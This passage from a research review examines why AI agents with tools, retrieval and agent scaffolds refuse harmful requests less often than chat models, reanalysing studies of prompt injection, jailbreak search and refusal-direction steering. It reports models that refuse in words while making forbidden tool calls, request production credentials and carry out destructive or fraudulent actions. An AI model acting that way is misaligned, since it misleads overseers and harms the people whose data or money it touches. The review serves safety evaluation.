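| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
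| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the choice of framework alone moved Sonnet's attack success rate by 8.6 points, from 40.0% to 48.6%. The data are too thin to support this. The paper doesn't state how many cases ran on Nanobot and NemoClaw, and its numbers point in two directions. The total of 2,520 runs equals seven configurations times 120 cases times three runs, which implies the full set. But 33.3% of 40 web cases would be 13.3 cases. All six rates for the two frameworks are whole multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 cases per type of attack and 72 in total. (Counting every run separately could also yield these rates from 120 cases, but it would take a coincidence.)

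With 72 cases on Nanobot, and treating the cases as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.086 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 120 + 0.486 × 0.514 / 72) ≈ 0.086 ± 0.145,

or from about −6 to +23 points. With 120 cases it would run from −4 to +21. Both intervals include zero, so Nanobot may be no more vulnerable than OpenClaw, or it may be much more so. A study with independent cases would need about 520 on each framework to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 points. Comparing the outcomes of identical attacks one by one would take fewer.

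If the number was 72, the cases may also have come from only three of the five fields, while OpenClaw's 40.0% covers all five. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in company server administration as in law, so a different mix of cases could by itself produce a gap of several points.

The same arithmetic weakens the claim that Nanobot reverses the order of the attacks, making emails more dangerous than skill files. Emails succeeded in 15 of 24 cases (62.5%) and skill files in 12 of 24 (50.0%). The differences between models are much more certain. The 35-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw has an interval of about 23 to 47 points.

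Conversation length may matter more than the framework. On a sample of eight finance cases, shortening the conversation from 64 turns to 10 lowered Sonnet's rate from 77.5% to 50.0% and GPT-5.1's from 95.0% to 75.0%. The sample is very small, but both rates fell, and a company that uses an agent usually gets longer conversations too.

On OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials to an outsider or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. The design has only 15 cases of each kind, so Sonnet's zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18% for each. The model chooses its own steps in all three frameworks, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of a fixed script.

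### Scaffolds and ability

A scaffold can also change how much harm a model does by making it better or worse at finishing tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how scaffolds affect task completion on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

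That 28-point gap excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the provider's software, and counting those crashes as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct agent also had somewhat different tools. Between the two scaffolds that shared the same tools, planner-actor-rater and a planner followed by an executor, the gap was 1.3 points for Opus but 26.2 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If scaffolds affect harmful tasks the way they affected these harmless ones, changing the scaffold could increase the number of attacks the model completes without making it more willing to attempt them.

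### The missing comparison

The most direct way to answer the question would be to build the same job as both a scripted workflow and an open-ended agent, with the same model, tools and permissions. A literature search found no study that did this, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

The closest attempt is a very small pilot by Gringras. It compared map-reduce, a fixed pipeline of three to five calls, with a Recursive Language Model, a scaffold in which the model decides how many calls to make. On TruthfulQA questions with long prompts, DeepSeek scored 69.7% with map-reduce and 80.0% with the Recursive Language Model. But the second score is based on only five answers, four of them correct, and that scaffold also replaced the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a question.

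Other studies vary the number of agents or their access to tools, but don't test the effect of planning freedom. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, wrote 210 tasks that limit what an agent may access or pass on, and checked every step of each run as well as the final answer. They found that violations accumulate as runs get longer. Their tasks come in versions for one agent and for a team, but in both the agents work in a loop of thinking, acting and observing. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives models the same prompts with and without tools, which isolates the effect of tool access.

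One obstacle is deciding what it means for a script and an agent to have "the same tools". A script that pays refunds calls the payment tool at one fixed point, while an agent can call it at any point. An experimenter could let the model fill in the amount and recipient in both systems, send both the same customers and forged receipts, and count wrong payments per case.

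## Experiments that compare refusals in chat with tool calls

Researchers have closely studied what happens to a model's refusals when it gets tools, which is one part of the move from workflow to agent. Most of these experiments leave the model very little to plan, so they come close to isolating the effect of tool access.

### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote each harmful request as a plain chat message, as a message to a model with tools, and as a message that also pressures that model to comply. Including harmless requests, there were 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each of five open-weight models received 384 harmful requests, each in all three versions. The system had no planner or memory. The model could answer in words, call one of five tools, or do both.

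A program checked the tool calls against 20 fixed rules. One rule flags requests for protected health data, and another flags entries like "skip_approval" where an approval ticket belongs. Fixed rules always give the same result for the same call, while a model used as a judge may not. The rules rarely raised false alarms, flagging 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools.

The main measure is conditioned divergence, which covers only the requests that the model refused in chat:

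conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat.

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 fraudulent refund requests. In chat, the model refuses 80 and agrees to 20. When it has a refund tool, it makes a forbidden payment for 16 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. The conditioned divergence is 16/80, or 20%. The overall rate of forbidden payments is 28%, but 12 of those 28 payments were for requests the model had agreed to in chat, so they aren't evidence that a refusal failed to carry over to tool use.

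| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Conditioned divergence | Conditioned divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama would look equally safe in a chat test, but with tools Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. The table's figures imply that Qwen made unsafe calls for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and about 62% of those it hadn't, so its chat refusals barely predicted whether it would make an unsafe call. For Llama the rates were 23% and about 48%, so unsafe calls were roughly half as likely for requests it had refused in chat.

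A model can show low divergence because it rarely calls tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so it seems reluctant to use tools at all.

The rules can also make a call look more dangerous than it would be in practice. In one run, a user asked Gemma to "quietly" fetch a patient's full record without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do so and asked for the patient's ID, but in the same turn it called the record tool using the made-up ID 12345 and with protected data switched on. The rule correctly flagged this call, but Gupta and colleagues recorded calls without running them, and a real hospital database might have returned nothing.

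### Refusing in words and making the call anyway

Gemma's reply is an example of what *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measures. Its GAP benchmark scores the text and the tool calls of the same run, with no separate chat run. It counts a gap when the model refuses in its final text after attempting a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, law and employment. Most requests used a jailbreak (wording meant to get a model to break its rules). The data set contains 17,420 runs, covering different system prompts, repetitions and harmless controls.

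One system prompt was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and one encouraged it to call tools proactively. The table shows the share of jailbreak runs without a forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 |
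| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 |

A few sentences in the system prompt changed the safe-call rate by 21 to 57 percentage points. As in Gringras's tests, an evaluator could therefore mistake the effect of different prompts for an effect of planning freedom.

Cartagena and Teixeira warn that Sonnet's lead mostly reflects its habit of not calling tools. For every model, only 11% to 24% of neutral-prompt runs with at least one tool call were safe. But making no call is the right outcome for a harmful request. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so looking only at runs with a call removes most of the cases where a model behaved well. The warning fits DeepSeek better, because its odd improvement under the tool-encouraging prompt came from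 making fewer calls of every kind.

Even with the safety prompt, the models refused in words but still attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs, nearly half of them in law. These 219 runs are about 5% of the jailbreak runs with this prompt, and about 14% of those with a forbidden call. In some of them, the model may have looked at the data, realized what it was, and then declined to pass it on. That would be less alarming than claiming to refuse while acting, though the query would still have reached the database. The model made exactly one forbidden call in 167 of the 219 runs, and the scoring can't distinguish the two explanations.

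Two other studies found the same behavior at different rates. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each given a single tool that fetches a web page. The models received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. Mistral 7B called the tool on 8% of the requests, the lowest share, and Mistral Nemo on 90%, the highest. Across all seven models, 33.6% of these calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

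The web tool only reads pages, so calling it does little damage in itself, and a model that doesn't call it can still give a harmful answer. Mistral 7B rarely fetched the page but gave a harmful answer from memory to 59.5% of the requests. An evaluation that scored only tool calls would have ranked it as the safest of the seven models, even though its overall rate of harmful answers was among the highest, at 67.2%.

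*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) reports 194,400 trials with 30 models in five languages. The requests were for plainly unethical office work, such as filtering out female job applicants, and the generic tools could serve good or bad purposes. Models made 16,822 calls that could change something and had at least one real argument. A judging model found a refusal or an ethical objection alongside a harmful call in 8.57% of these cases. The figure is uncertain because a human reviewer confirmed only two thirds of such labels in a small Portuguese sample. The rate was 50% for Llama 4 Scout and below 2% for 13 of the 27 models that made such calls.

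In all three studies, most harmful calls came with no refusal. A monitor that treats a written refusal as evidence that the model took no harmful action would miss the rest, but compliance without a refusal is the more common problem.

### What happened when software blocked the calls

Cartagena and Teixeira also ran each test with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, the software made models less likely to make a forbidden call and then reveal personal data. The share of runs where this happened fell by 6 percentage points for Sonnet and by up to 31 for GLM. The software had no detectable effect on how often any model attempted a forbidden call, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points.

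The paper concludes that blocking stops harmful actions but doesn't deter the model from attempting them. But its test could hardly have detected deterrence, because a run counted as unsafe from the first forbidden attempt, and the model had no sign of the blocking until it made one. Telling the model about the block in advance, or counting its further attempts after a denial, would test deterrence more fairly.

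One of Sonnet's runs suggests that safeguards might even encourage models to attempt unsafe tool calls. In its reasoning, Sonnet correctly identified a jailbreak and stated that it should not help bypass security. It then decided to let the tools' access controls determine whether the user had permission, and requested four production credentials. The software blocked the requests, but the same reasoning would have exposed the credentials in a system without access controls.

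The practical lesson for testers is to record attempts as well as completed actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* also recommends this, based on simulated bank transfers with a $1,000 limit. Llama 3.1 70B never endorsed a violation when it could only write, but with a payment tool it attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the type of request. The paper's evidence that blocking hides attempts is weaker, because it compares an 82% attempt rate in a version with blocking to a 41% completion rate in a version without it. Blocking can't explain the lower figure if it was switched off.

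### How much changes when the tool is only visible

A model given tools usually also gets a new role, a list of tool descriptions and an instruction to act. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) added these one after another. They tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and kept the wording of each task the same.

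The experiment compared refusal rates in four conditions. The first was ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools, and this changed refusal rates by at most about 8 points, usually upwards. The third made the tools visible but told the model to answer in prose, and the fourth told it to carry out the task with the tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 96% with the agent prompt, 40% with visible tools and 10% when told to use them.

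Across the eight models, refusals fell by 16 to 84 points between chat and the last condition. Visible tools alone accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop. That range is probably too high, because the agent prompt still included an instruction to make tool calls, which contradicted the instruction to answer in prose. After Rodríguez and colleagues removed the tool-call instruction, visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop.

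The scoring method also differed between conditions. A judging model read the replies in the conditions without tools, while a program checked for harmful calls in the conditions with tools. If the program counted harmful answers in prose as refusals, the true drop in refusals was larger than the reported one.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with other requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of them in chat and 3% when its input also contained an agent role, instructions for using tools and the tool descriptions. The same model's chat refusal rates of 58% and 94% on the two sets of requests show that the rate depends heavily on the choice of requests.

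### The refusal direction

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The difference is called a refusal direction because, in some chat models, adding it to the activations makes the model refuse more and removing it makes the model refuse less. Researchers can then score a new request by how far its activations point in that direction.

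Gupta and colleagues found that this score was lower with tools than in chat for four of their five models, all except Llama 3.1 70B. In all five, a low score predicted unsafe calls. When a harmful request that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that didn't, the request that led to the unsafe call had the lower score 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls or only predicts them, the researchers also set the score back to its value in chat and ran the model again. This prevented 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made only about 40. In most of these cases, the model called no tool at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

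The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts at all more than how safely it acts. Further strengthening eliminated nearly all unsafe calls only at settings where the model also stopped making most harmless calls or produced gibberish. The direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models. Removing it lowered chat refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but raised them in Qwen and Gemma.

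Pan and colleagues traced part of the weakening to the format of the tool descriptions. Developers usually supply these as a schema, a nested structure that lists each function's name, inputs and data types. In chat, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal score was higher for a harmful request than for a harmless one 93% of the time. With schemas in the input, this fell to 74%. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text brought it back to 89%, while keeping the schema but replacing its words with nonsense brought it only to 78%. An equally long chat prompt had almost no effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that models have learned from tool-use training to treat a schema as a cue to act. Having the model first judge each request, with the tools described in plain text, raised average refusals of harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models.

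Rodríguez and colleagues interpret similar measurements differently, stressing how much of the harm signal survives with tools. For the same Llama model, the signal separated harmful from harmless requests with 95% accuracy in chat and 81% with tools, by the same pairwise measure. At equal harm scores, the models refused less often with tools, as if the threshold for refusal were higher. Both explanations could be partly right, since a weaker signal and a higher threshold would each reduce refusals.

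The refusals that remained with tools were also easier to overcome. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then used an automated search to find added text that would make it comply. For Qwen3 8B, the search succeeded within 40 steps on 92% of the requests with tools and 25% in chat. For Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded within the same limit on 100% with tools and 0% in chat.

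### Training in chat sometimes helps

Nawal and colleagues tested whether training a model to refuse in chat changes its tool calls, which it would not do if refusals in text and decisions about tools were entirely separate. They trained each of their models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls, and its harmful requests differed from those in the test.

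After training, the rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, and all three still called the tool on at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four results were less useful because Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmless calls, Qwen2.5 7B began to repeat tool-call markers, and the remaining two models stopped calling the tool on harmless requests. With one training run per model, some of the variation may be chance. Still, the three successes are consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on ethical advice in chat sharply reduced blackmail by an agent.

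### Newer models and prompts that name the tools

Most of the steepest losses are in models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and larger and newer models tend to do better. In Lumen-bench, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive call in response to any harmful request. Gemini also completed all 110 harmless control tasks, so it wasn't just avoiding tools.

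*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests with images, with and without tools for zooming, reading text, labeling objects and running code. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by 5.7 points on average. The problem persisted in models released in the first half of 2026, with the rate rising from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. These increases are modest, and they concern harmful final answers, because the tools could only examine the image.

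The content of the tool results doesn't seem to explain the increase. Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original image, and the average failure rate was 34.2% with one version and 34.0% with the other. They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is harder to interpret because a model may make more tool calls once it has started to comply.

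Another objection is that wording may cause part of the divergence in *Behavior Beyond Text*, where the chat requests don't mention tools but the matching requests often name one. Other experiments suggest that wording isn't the main cause. Cartagena and Teixeira named a tool in half of their requests, and this made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, whose safe-call rate was 10 points lower on those requests. When Nawal and colleagues left out the web address, six of their seven models made one up and still called the tool on 16% to 58% of harmful requests. Rodríguez and colleagues excluded tasks that hinted at a specific tool and still found large drops.

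### What this means for workflows

All of these losses can occur without a model that plans. Gupta and colleagues scored a single reply, and three quarters of the 219 gap cases involved one forbidden call. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, many refusals disappeared once the tool was visible. A scripted workflow can reproduce these conditions exactly. For example, the refund desk's code might give the model a customer's letter and a refund tool, allow at most one call and then close the case. Although the code fixes the order of steps, the model may still pay a fraudster whose request it would have refused in chat.

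The shop could avoid this by giving the model no tool. The model would write a recommendation, and the code would decide whether to pay. But if the code follows every recommendation, the model still controls the payment. And if the recommendation has to fit a schema, the format itself might weaken refusals. Pan and colleagues' results make that plausible, although the schemas they tested describe tools rather than a form to fill in.

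For transfer, the important difference may therefore be whether a test includes tool calls. A chat test, or a test of a workflow that only drafts text, would miss this loss of refusals. A test of a workflow with a live refund tool could detect it before the shop builds an agent, if the tester gives the model harmful requests and scores the calls it attempts. Runs this short can't show how much the failure rate would rise once the agent also chose its own steps.

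## Experiments that add the parts of an agent one at a time

Besides giving a chat model tools, an agent scaffold may copy the user's goal into the system prompt, prompt the model for one action at a time, keep a log of earlier actions and add web pages to the model's input. Several research groups have added these parts separately to find out which ones lower the refusal rate.

### From a chat model to a web agent

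In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a plain chat model and added components of OpenHands, an open-source agent platform that can operate a web browser, until they had the complete agent. At each stage they sent the same 10 harmful requests, three times each, and relied mainly on human judges to classify the results. They counted a result as a clear refusal if the model declined and stopped.

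| Configuration | Clear refusals | Runs (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 100% | 30 |
| Plus the goal in the system prompt | 93.3% | 28 |
| Plus actions written step by step | 73.3% | 22 |
| Plus a record of actions and observations (complete agent) | 53.3% | 16 |

The complete agent finished the harmful task in 10 of the 30 runs (33.3%). The paper's headline rate of 46.6% also includes runs in which the agent neither refused nor finished the task.

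OpenHands puts the goal in the system prompt to keep the model focused on it during a long run. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this weakens refusals because the system prompt normally holds the developer's general instructions, and safety training rarely covers harmful requests there. Moving the goal to the system prompt reduced the number of refusals by only two on its own, but it may have mattered more in combination with other changes. When the goal appeared only in the user's message, GPT-4o refused all 30 requests, both when instructed to plan everything first and when instructed to act step by step. Each result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

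With the goal in the system prompt as well, the model clearly refused 25 of 30 requests (83.3%) when it planned everything first and 22 of 30 (73.3%) when it acted step by step. Chiang and colleagues conclude that acting step by step makes the model more vulnerable. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.833 − 0.733 ± 1.96 × √(0.833 × 0.167 / 30 + 0.733 × 0.267 / 30) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.21,

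or from −11 to +31 percentage points. Even if the two methods were equally safe, a gap this large would appear about half the time. The runs are probably not independent either, because each request ran three times, and a single request that changed from always refused to never refused would account for the whole gap. A study would need about 265 independent runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

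The comparison is also a weak test of planning freedom. The model wrote its own plan in both versions, and neither version had a working browser at this stage, so the step-by-step model had no results to react to. The requests were openly harmful and contained no prompt injections, so the comparison didn't test a known defence against injection, which is to commit to a plan before reading outside text.

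Refusals fell by another six when the last component, the record of actions and observations, was added. This record gives the model page text, a history of earlier actions and much more input to read, and it lets the model change course in response to what happens for the first time. The study can't separate these effects. The total fall from 30 refusals to 16 is unlikely to be chance, but none of the three steps is significant at the usual 5% level by itself in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

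Paraphrasing may explain part of the fall. OpenHands has a model rewrite the user's request before passing it on, which can make a harmful request sound milder. When Chiang and colleagues turned off this rewriting in the complete agent, clear refusals rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, although the share of completed harmful tasks didn't change. A scripted workflow could contain the same step.

### Mock-up and real websites

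These browser runs used imitations of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. When Chiang and colleagues moved the complete agent to real websites, clear refusals fell from 53.3% to 10%, or three of 30 runs. In another seven runs the agent refused in words but still took at least one action, much like the models that wrote a refusal alongside a harmful tool call. Chiang and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that an agent might behave worse on the imitations because it could tell they were fake.

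The agent completed harmful tasks less often on real sites (3.3%, from a single run) than on the mock-ups (33.3%), even though it attempted them more often. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to real pages being harder to operate. The mock-up test therefore overstated how much damage this agent could do and understated how often it would try.

Changing the websites lowered the rate of clear refusals by 43 percentage points, more than twice the drop from adding any single component, while the model, its tools and its freedom to plan stayed the same.

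### How much one lookup does

Text from outside sources may explain some of the loss. *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models without retrieval, with access to Wikipedia and with access to the open web. Four were small open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. The open-web agents had two versions, one built with the Agno framework and the other with AutoGen. A separate model trained for grading scored the answers on two tests of bias and two of harmful requests.

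The table averages the refusal rates of four of the models. It leaves out Qwen because the paper gives identical Qwen figures for XSTest and SafeArena in all eight configurations, which is probably a copying error.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web, Agno | Open web, AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 91% | 68% | 64% | 61% |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 74% | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| XSTest (harm) | 97% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
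| SafeArena (harm) | 83% | 63% | 59% | 57% |
| Average | 86% | 66% | 65% | 63% |

Access to Wikipedia alone lowered refusals by about 20 points, and access to the open web lowered them by only 1 to 4 points more. This is evidence against the idea that the models mainly pick up bad behavior from bad websites.

The bias results may be weak evidence about safety. Yu and colleagues turned the BBQ items into short questions, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. A model that looks up employment statistics and reports them has stopped refusing, but it hasn't necessarily become more prejudiced. On the harm tests, a lookup can also make the question seem to be about something else. When asked about self-injury, one agent ran a search, found pages on a traditional form of body art, and summarized those instead of declining.

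To test whether more searching makes an agent less safe, Yu and colleagues built three Wikipedia agents on Llama 3.2 3B. One retrieved a single document with a single query. Another searched four times and retrieved ten documents each time, and a third did the same with better queries. Retrieving a single document caused most of the drop in safety, and they describe the further decreases from repeated searching as minor. They show these results only in a bar chart. The Wikipedia agent in their main experiment lowered the same model's refusal rate from 80% to 50% on BBQ, from 75% to 43% on AIR-Bench, from 98% to 86% on XSTest and from 82% to 65% on SafeArena.

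The better queries raised the share of relevant documents found on a separate fact-checking data set from 16.8% to 49.7%, and safety did not get worse. The number of search rounds seems to have been fixed at four, so the model wrote the queries but didn't decide when to stop. The experiment therefore compares a short lookup routine with a longer one and doesn't test what happens when the model controls the search.

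An additional experiment addresses that question more directly. The refusal rate on XSTest was 97% without retrieval, 88% for an agent with web search, 85% for one that also had email, files, code and planning, and 79% for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Yu and colleagues interpret this as safety degrading more as autonomy increases. But the gap between 88% and 85% is well within the margin of error, and the agent with more tools did slightly better than the search-only agent on the paper's separate 1-to-5 safety score. Operator is a finished product with its own prompts and safeguards, so its lower rate could have many causes.

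Refusals fell less in larger models. On XSTest, Wikipedia access lowered refusals by 31 points for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and by 6 points for the 27-billion version. On SafeArena, the drops were 58 and 21 points. Yu and colleagues stress that a gap remains even in the largest version, but the trend suggests that results from 3-billion-parameter models overstate the problem for stronger ones.

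### The same page delivered in different ways

Turning a model into a search agent changes its instructions, its input format and the text it reads. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated the effects of these changes with a framework called AgentREVEAL. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and stored a copy of each page so every version of the experiment used the same text. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The averages below cover eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

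| Condition | What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The page text pasted in with the request | 2.47 |
| DEFER | An instruction to fetch the page, then the request in the next turn | 2.44 |
| Agent | The request together with an instruction to fetch the page | 2.66 |

Pasting in the text raised the score by 0.67, about three quarters of the 0.86 rise in the agent condition. The remaining 0.19 was less consistent across models. Five of the eight scored higher with the tool than with pasted text, and the other three scored slightly lower.

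The DEFER condition (short for "Decoupled Execution of Fetching and Explicit Request") helps explain that remainder. It used the same tool and tool instructions as the agent condition, so those can't be why the agent scored higher. The main difference was that in DEFER the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues call the effect commitment bias: a model that has already acted on a harmful request becomes less likely to refuse it.

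They also checked whether DEFER works only because a second turn gives the model another chance to refuse. In six models given the pages most helpful to the harmful request, DEFER lowered the score by 0.29. Adding a harmless greeting before the ordinary combined request lowered it by 0.10, so the extra turn explains about a third of the benefit. DEFER didn't make the models less useful, and on 94 trivia questions it raised average accuracy across seven models from 68.5% to 85.0%.

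This result doesn't depend on the model's freedom to plan, because the user's message ordered the fetch and supplied the address in both tool conditions. The conditions differed in the order of two steps, which a programmer can set. If the finding carries over to the refund desk, a script that shows the model a customer's letter before loading the shop's reference pages could reproduce the agent's weakness, and loading the pages first could avoid it.

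### Why warnings can raise compliance

Some of the pages argued against the harmful act or explained how to prevent it. The average score with these pages was 2.25, still well above the 1.80 without any page. Scores rose for seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable for five.

Nawal and colleagues think the topic of the page matters more than its advice. A page about responding to bomb threats describes what such threats look like, and may prompt the model to draw on related knowledge from its training. In one case, Qwen2.5 14B refused to write a threat without a page, but wrote one after fetching an emergency plan that contained no example. In responses like this from two Qwen models, about 90% of three-word sequences didn't appear in the page, so the models weren't copying.

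If this explanation is right, a warning about an unrelated topic should not raise the score. Off-topic warnings averaged 1.70, slightly below the score without a page. This also counts against the simpler explanation that models comply because the prompt tells them to answer "based on the content", since that wording stayed the same. But an irrelevant page may also lower the score by giving the model an easy way to avoid complying, such as replying that the page doesn't contain the answer.

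A further test kept the warning but removed its words about the harmful topic. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimated chance that an answer opened like a refusal was 83% without a page, 18% with the full warning and 65% with the edited one. The researchers had picked requests for which the warning had already raised harm, so these figures show how the effect might work rather than how common it is. The measure is also crude because it counts openings such as "I", which can begin a helpful answer too.

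Warning pages had a small effect in several stronger models, raising the score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Commitment bias was positive in five of six closed models but reversed in DeepSeek V3, which was more harmful under DEFER.

### When the model chooses whether to look

In their main experiments, Nawal and colleagues told the model which page to fetch. In another experiment, they gave 11 models only the harmful request and an optional web tool, with a prompt that encouraged them to consult the web. The models tried to fetch a page for between 1.4% of requests (o4-mini) and 85.1% (Qwen2.5 3B), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 26.7%. The researchers didn't score the answers, so the experiment shows how often models choose to consult outside text, but not how harmful the resulting answers are.

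The same team's later study of the decision to call a tool did score the answers, and this time it supplied the page address. Nawal and colleagues found that, on average across seven models, 74.5% of the calls for harmful requests led to a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers after 60.1% of its calls and never when it made no call. Fetching may not have caused all of that harm, because a model is more likely to fetch a page for a request it is already going to fulfil.

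Letting the model choose whether to call the tool may protect users. Three closed models in that study called the tool for 93% to 99% of harmless requests but only 21% to 44% of harmful ones. A script that always fetches a page before prompting the model for an answer would remove this chance to decline and give the model relevant text every time. In this respect, a workflow could be less safe than an agent built on the same model.

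### Models released in 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of Chiang and colleagues' step-by-step experiment, or of the AgentREVEAL conditions, on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is Takehi and colleagues' study of image requests. Their models could choose among four tools and decide how often to use them, so the rise in the rate at which they failed to refuse combines the effects of tool access and a little freedom to plan.

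In a test of prompt wording on five closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 points with a structured one. Changing the prompt's structure shifted the failure rate by at most half a point.

The position of the request mattered more. When Takehi and colleagues repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, the failure rate fell for every model, by 7.6% on average. They think the harmful request gets lost as tool results pile up. Any scaffold can repeat the request, whether code or the model controls the steps. With tools, 52% of refusals opened with a description of the image, compared with about 19% without tools.

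The record of past actions can also affect what some current models do. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) showed models a log of three harmful actions and asked for the next action. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful action in 76 of 100 scenarios, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did.

### What is left for planning freedom

Retrieved text is the best-supported cause of part of the drop in safety from chat to agent. In AgentREVEAL, with the page held fixed, retrieved text accounts for about three quarters of the rise in harmfulness, and the order in which the page is fetched and the question is asked seems to account for most of the rest. These proportions come from small and medium-sized open-weight models answering harmful questions, so they may not apply to a large model that sends payments.

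Prompt layout also contributes, but the size of its effect is less certain. Putting the goal in the system prompt reduced GPT-4o's refusals by two out of 30, and paraphrasing the goal may have reduced them by four. Takehi and colleagues' experiment with repeating the request is better evidence, because it covers 11 models and changes little besides the end of the model's input.

The only direct estimate of the effect of planning freedom is the 10-point gap between planning first and acting step by step, and the true gap could easily be zero. Planning freedom may still have an effect. The last step of Chiang and colleagues' build-up added the ability to react to results along with page text and action logs, so some of that 20-point fall might be due to this ability.

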